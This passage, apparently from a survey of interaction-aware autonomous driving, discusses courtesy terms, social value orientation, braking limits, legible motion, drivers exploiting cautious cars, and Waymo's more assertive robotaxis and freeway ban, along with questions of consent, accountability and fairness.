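Sun and colleagues argue that adding the driver's whole cost to the robot's objective could make the car too conservative, because the car would be penalised for inconvenience it did not cause. But with the fully helpful alternative, their term has exactly the same effect as adding her whole cost. The driver can never do better than she does under that alternative, so the maximum in the term never takes effect, and the term differs from her cost only by a constant that does not depend on the car's plan.

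Courtesy to one person can also inconvenience another. In a further simulation, the robot car has to enter the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction. With a high enough λ, it backs up to block a car behind it until the oncoming driver has passed. The objective counts only the oncoming driver's inconvenience, so the robot car holds up another driver to help her.

To test whether people are courteous in this sense, Sun and colleagues fitted reward functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway and tested them on 53 others. The reward function with a courtesy term produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This supports including courtesy in a model of human driving, but it does not show that people would like a courteous robot car, and Sun and colleagues warn that human driving may not be the right thing for a car to imitate. They leave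 λ to the designer and suggest setting it higher when the car has no passenger.

A simpler courtesy term needs no estimate of the driver's reward. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) penalises the car by (v_L − v_H)², where v_L is the speed limit and v_H the speed of the human driver behind it. The measure is easy to check, but it penalises the car even when the driver is going slowly by choice and the car is not holding her up.

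### Weighting other people's rewards

Psychologists call the weight that a driver gives to others' payoffs, written w in the merging game, her *social value orientation* (SVO). Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ. For a robot, the objective becomes

cos(φ) · R_R + sin(φ) · R_H

An angle of 0° is egoistic, 45° is prosocial, 90° is altruistic, and −45° is competitive, so the robot gains when the other person loses. In the cutting-in example, 45° gives both rewards equal weight and produces the same plan, 0.57, as λ = 1. At −45° the car makes a full merge and the driver loses 0.5 points. Unlike the courtesy term, this objective also rewards the robot for making the driver better off than she would have been without it.

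Schwarting and colleagues tested how well SVO predicts people's behaviour, using 92 recorded merges on another Californian highway. They scaled the squared errors so that a model that ignored interaction had an error of 1.

| Model of the drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.00 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed SVO for each driver | 0.82 |
| Game with SVO updated during the merge | 0.75 |

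Most of the improvement came from SVO rather than the game-theoretic model. But a driver's estimated SVO can change quickly. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic, then prosocial as she dropped back, then egoistic again once the other car had moved in. The SVO angle may therefore describe her behaviour at that moment better than her character.

A designer still has to choose the robot's angle, and these data do not show which is right. Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (p < 0.002), so a car that copied people would be most competitive when it needed another driver to let it in. Schwarting and colleagues also suggest that the user could set the angle, which would let a passenger in a hurry decide how much other people should lose.

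Estimating people's SVO also raises a problem of fairness. In one of the simulations, a robot car waiting to turn left lets two egoistic drivers pass and turns in front of an altruistic one, who slows down for it. That is the safe choice, but if every robot car does the same, considerate drivers will bear most of the delay. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) goes further and trains cars to change how people drive for the benefit of the whole group, which can gain even if the driver who has to slow down does not.

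### Limits on braking and delay

A large enough gain to the robot can outweigh any fixed λ. If a full merge mattered ten times as much to the car in the cutting-in example, it would cut in by 0.93 even at λ = 1, and the driver would lose 0.43. A designer can prevent this with a hard limit. If the car may never make the driver brake by more than 0.2, it cannot cut in by more than 0.4, however urgent its trip, and her loss is at most 0.08.

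The limit applies to the other driver's predicted braking, so it is only as reliable as the model making the prediction. An engineer should compare the predictions with how hard drivers actually brake. The car also needs an exception for emergencies, when making someone brake may prevent a crash. Limiting the effect of each encounter doesn't limit the total effect. If a fleet delayed people by two seconds in each of a million encounters a day, they would spend a combined 23 days waiting every day.

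### Motion that shows what the robot will do

Dragan's measure of readable motion, described earlier, helps people predict the rest of a movement they have already started watching. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, instead try to teach people what the robot cares about, so that they can predict it in new situations. The robot picks a set of scenes E₁ to E_n to demonstrate its behaviour in:

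max over E₁, …, E_n of P(θ_R | ξ₁, …, ξ_n)

where ξ_i is the path it would take in scene i, and P is the probability that an observer would then give to its true reward parameters. This is IRL with the roles reversed. People cannot compare paths exactly, so in one version each path d metres from what a candidate θ would produce multiplies that candidate's probability by exp(−cd), where c sets how sharply observers tell paths apart.

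Suppose an observer thinks a car is equally likely to be aggressive or defensive. On an empty road, both types would drive the same way, so she learns nothing. If the car then merges ahead of someone, on a path that is on average 2 metres from the one a defensive car would have taken, she becomes 88 per cent sure it is aggressive when c = 1.

In a user study, Huang and colleagues measured how well people anticipated what a simulated car would do in new scenes. People did significantly better after seeing examples chosen with one of the approximate models of human inference than after seeing examples chosen by assuming perfect inference. The other approximate models did no better than that assumption. The examples also had to cover the car's different strategies, because someone who has only seen it cut in will not expect it to brake and merge behind.

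Such training suits a passenger or a co-worker, but a driver who meets the robot car once gets none, so she has to rely on its signals and movement. Clear motion does not stop a merge from inconveniencing her, but it gives her time to brake gently or refuse to give way.

### People who take advantage of a cautious robot

People also influence robots. In the merging game, a driver who knows that the car always waits gets 3 points by continuing every time, and the car never gets more than 1. She would do better by yielding only if the car went ahead in more than 21 per cent of encounters whether or not she yielded, and no designer should accept the resulting crashes.

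In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) tested whether people exploit this kind of caution. They showed simulator videos to 36 licensed drivers, 12 each classed by a questionnaire as aggressive, moderate or defensive. In the first six scenes, participants followed either an automated car or a human-driven one, and the automated car was more likely to make defensive choices. In four further scenes, the video stopped before it was clear what the other car would do, and participants said whether they would, for example, turn left in front of it or wait.

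Aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of the automated cars than of the human-driven ones, but defensive drivers treated both alike. Participants only said what they would do, with no risk of a crash, and the researchers had coloured the automated cars purple and identified them before each scene. Still, the difference between the groups suggests that designers should make a car more assertive only towards the few drivers who exploit it.

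In *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, a full-scale simulator study, drivers were told that the automated cars were cautious. Drivers valued their options differently when interacting with those cars, but their driving only partly reflected this.

In the two-step merging game, the driver gained 1.5 points by closing the gap on a car that always pulls back to avoid a crash. No matter how assertively such a car begins, only an outside penalty larger than that gain, such as a fine or disapproval, will deter her. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* likewise starts from the premise that people exploit cautious vehicles only when they gain more than they lose by breaking social rules. Its virtual-reality experiment varies the behaviour of bystanders and the threat of punishment.

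### Robotaxis that became more assertive

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has made its cars less likely to give way. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian was nearly across. By December, Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) had reported cars changing lanes in a tunnel and one setting off from a four-way stop alongside another car instead of waiting its turn. In an interview carried by KRWG (2025), Bindley said that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to let the other driver go, but had become more likely to go itself.

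Waymo made the change deliberately. A Waymo product director told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic and the service could not otherwise have grown in San Francisco. He did not say that people had been exploiting the cars, and these reports don't show whether Waymo's planner uses an influence term.

Residents disagreed about the result. One regular passenger now took Waymos downtown, where she had found them too timid before. A car startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Another resident did not want to sit behind a car that stopped fully on an empty street, but did not entirely trust it to judge when rolling through was safe. The parameter λ is meant to settle this trade-off between saving passengers time and frightening pedestrians.

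Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. But crash figures leave out hard braking, delay and fear. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency services.

That November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, mainly because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department also cited an incident in which police were holding back traffic to clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars* that a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. The company then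 suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes a recall to correct how the cars handle closed lanes and intersections where traffic is directed by hand.

Edging into a gap gets a car through a four-way stop, but it was the wrong thing to do in front of police who had closed the road. The ban was not a ruling against assertive driving in general. A limit on how much the car could make others brake would not have helped, because the car needed to recognise that it had no right to enter the gap at all.

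### Consent and accountability

The people in Ma and Zhang's experiment gave informed consent, and a university board approved the study. The diners in Trautman's cafeteria had a warning sign at the door. When a robotaxi nudges a driver to find out whether she is paying attention, she has neither consented nor been warned, although she runs a real risk.

A car can't ask every road user for permission, and human drivers don't ask either. A designer could reasonably allow manoeuvres that the car needs for its trip and that a considerate driver would also make, even if the car learns something from them. A nudge whose only purpose is to gather information is much harder to justify, particularly if the company keeps the information for later use.

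Surveys can inform such rules by showing how people think risk should be shared out. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans how automated cars should drive in everyday traffic. Participants did not simply want to minimise collisions, and were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others. However, a majority's willingness to accept risk does not mean that the particular cyclist whom a car passes has consented to it.

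Accountability was also incomplete. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, California law did not yet let officers cite a car without a driver. An interaction-aware controller could make responsibility easier to trace because, unlike a policy that turns sensor readings directly into steering, it predicts how a nearby human driver will respond before it acts. If the company has to keep those predictions, an investigator can see whether the controller predicted that its action would make the driver brake, and how much weight its objective gave to that.

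A learned reward may also protect some people less than others. The weight λ multiplies R_H, whose estimated scale depends on the assumed β. At β = 1, the driver who yielded in 8 of 10 encounters appeared to gain 1.39 points by yielding, but one who yields in 6 of 10 appears to gain only 0.41. The second driver may care just as much but act less consistently, perhaps because she is a beginner. The car would still infer that she cares less and give her less courtesy.

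This argument comes from the formula, not from measurements of real groups, but a designer can test it by comparing how hard the car makes different people brake, including novices, older drivers and cyclists. She can also set the same limits for all of them instead of relying on each person's estimated reward.
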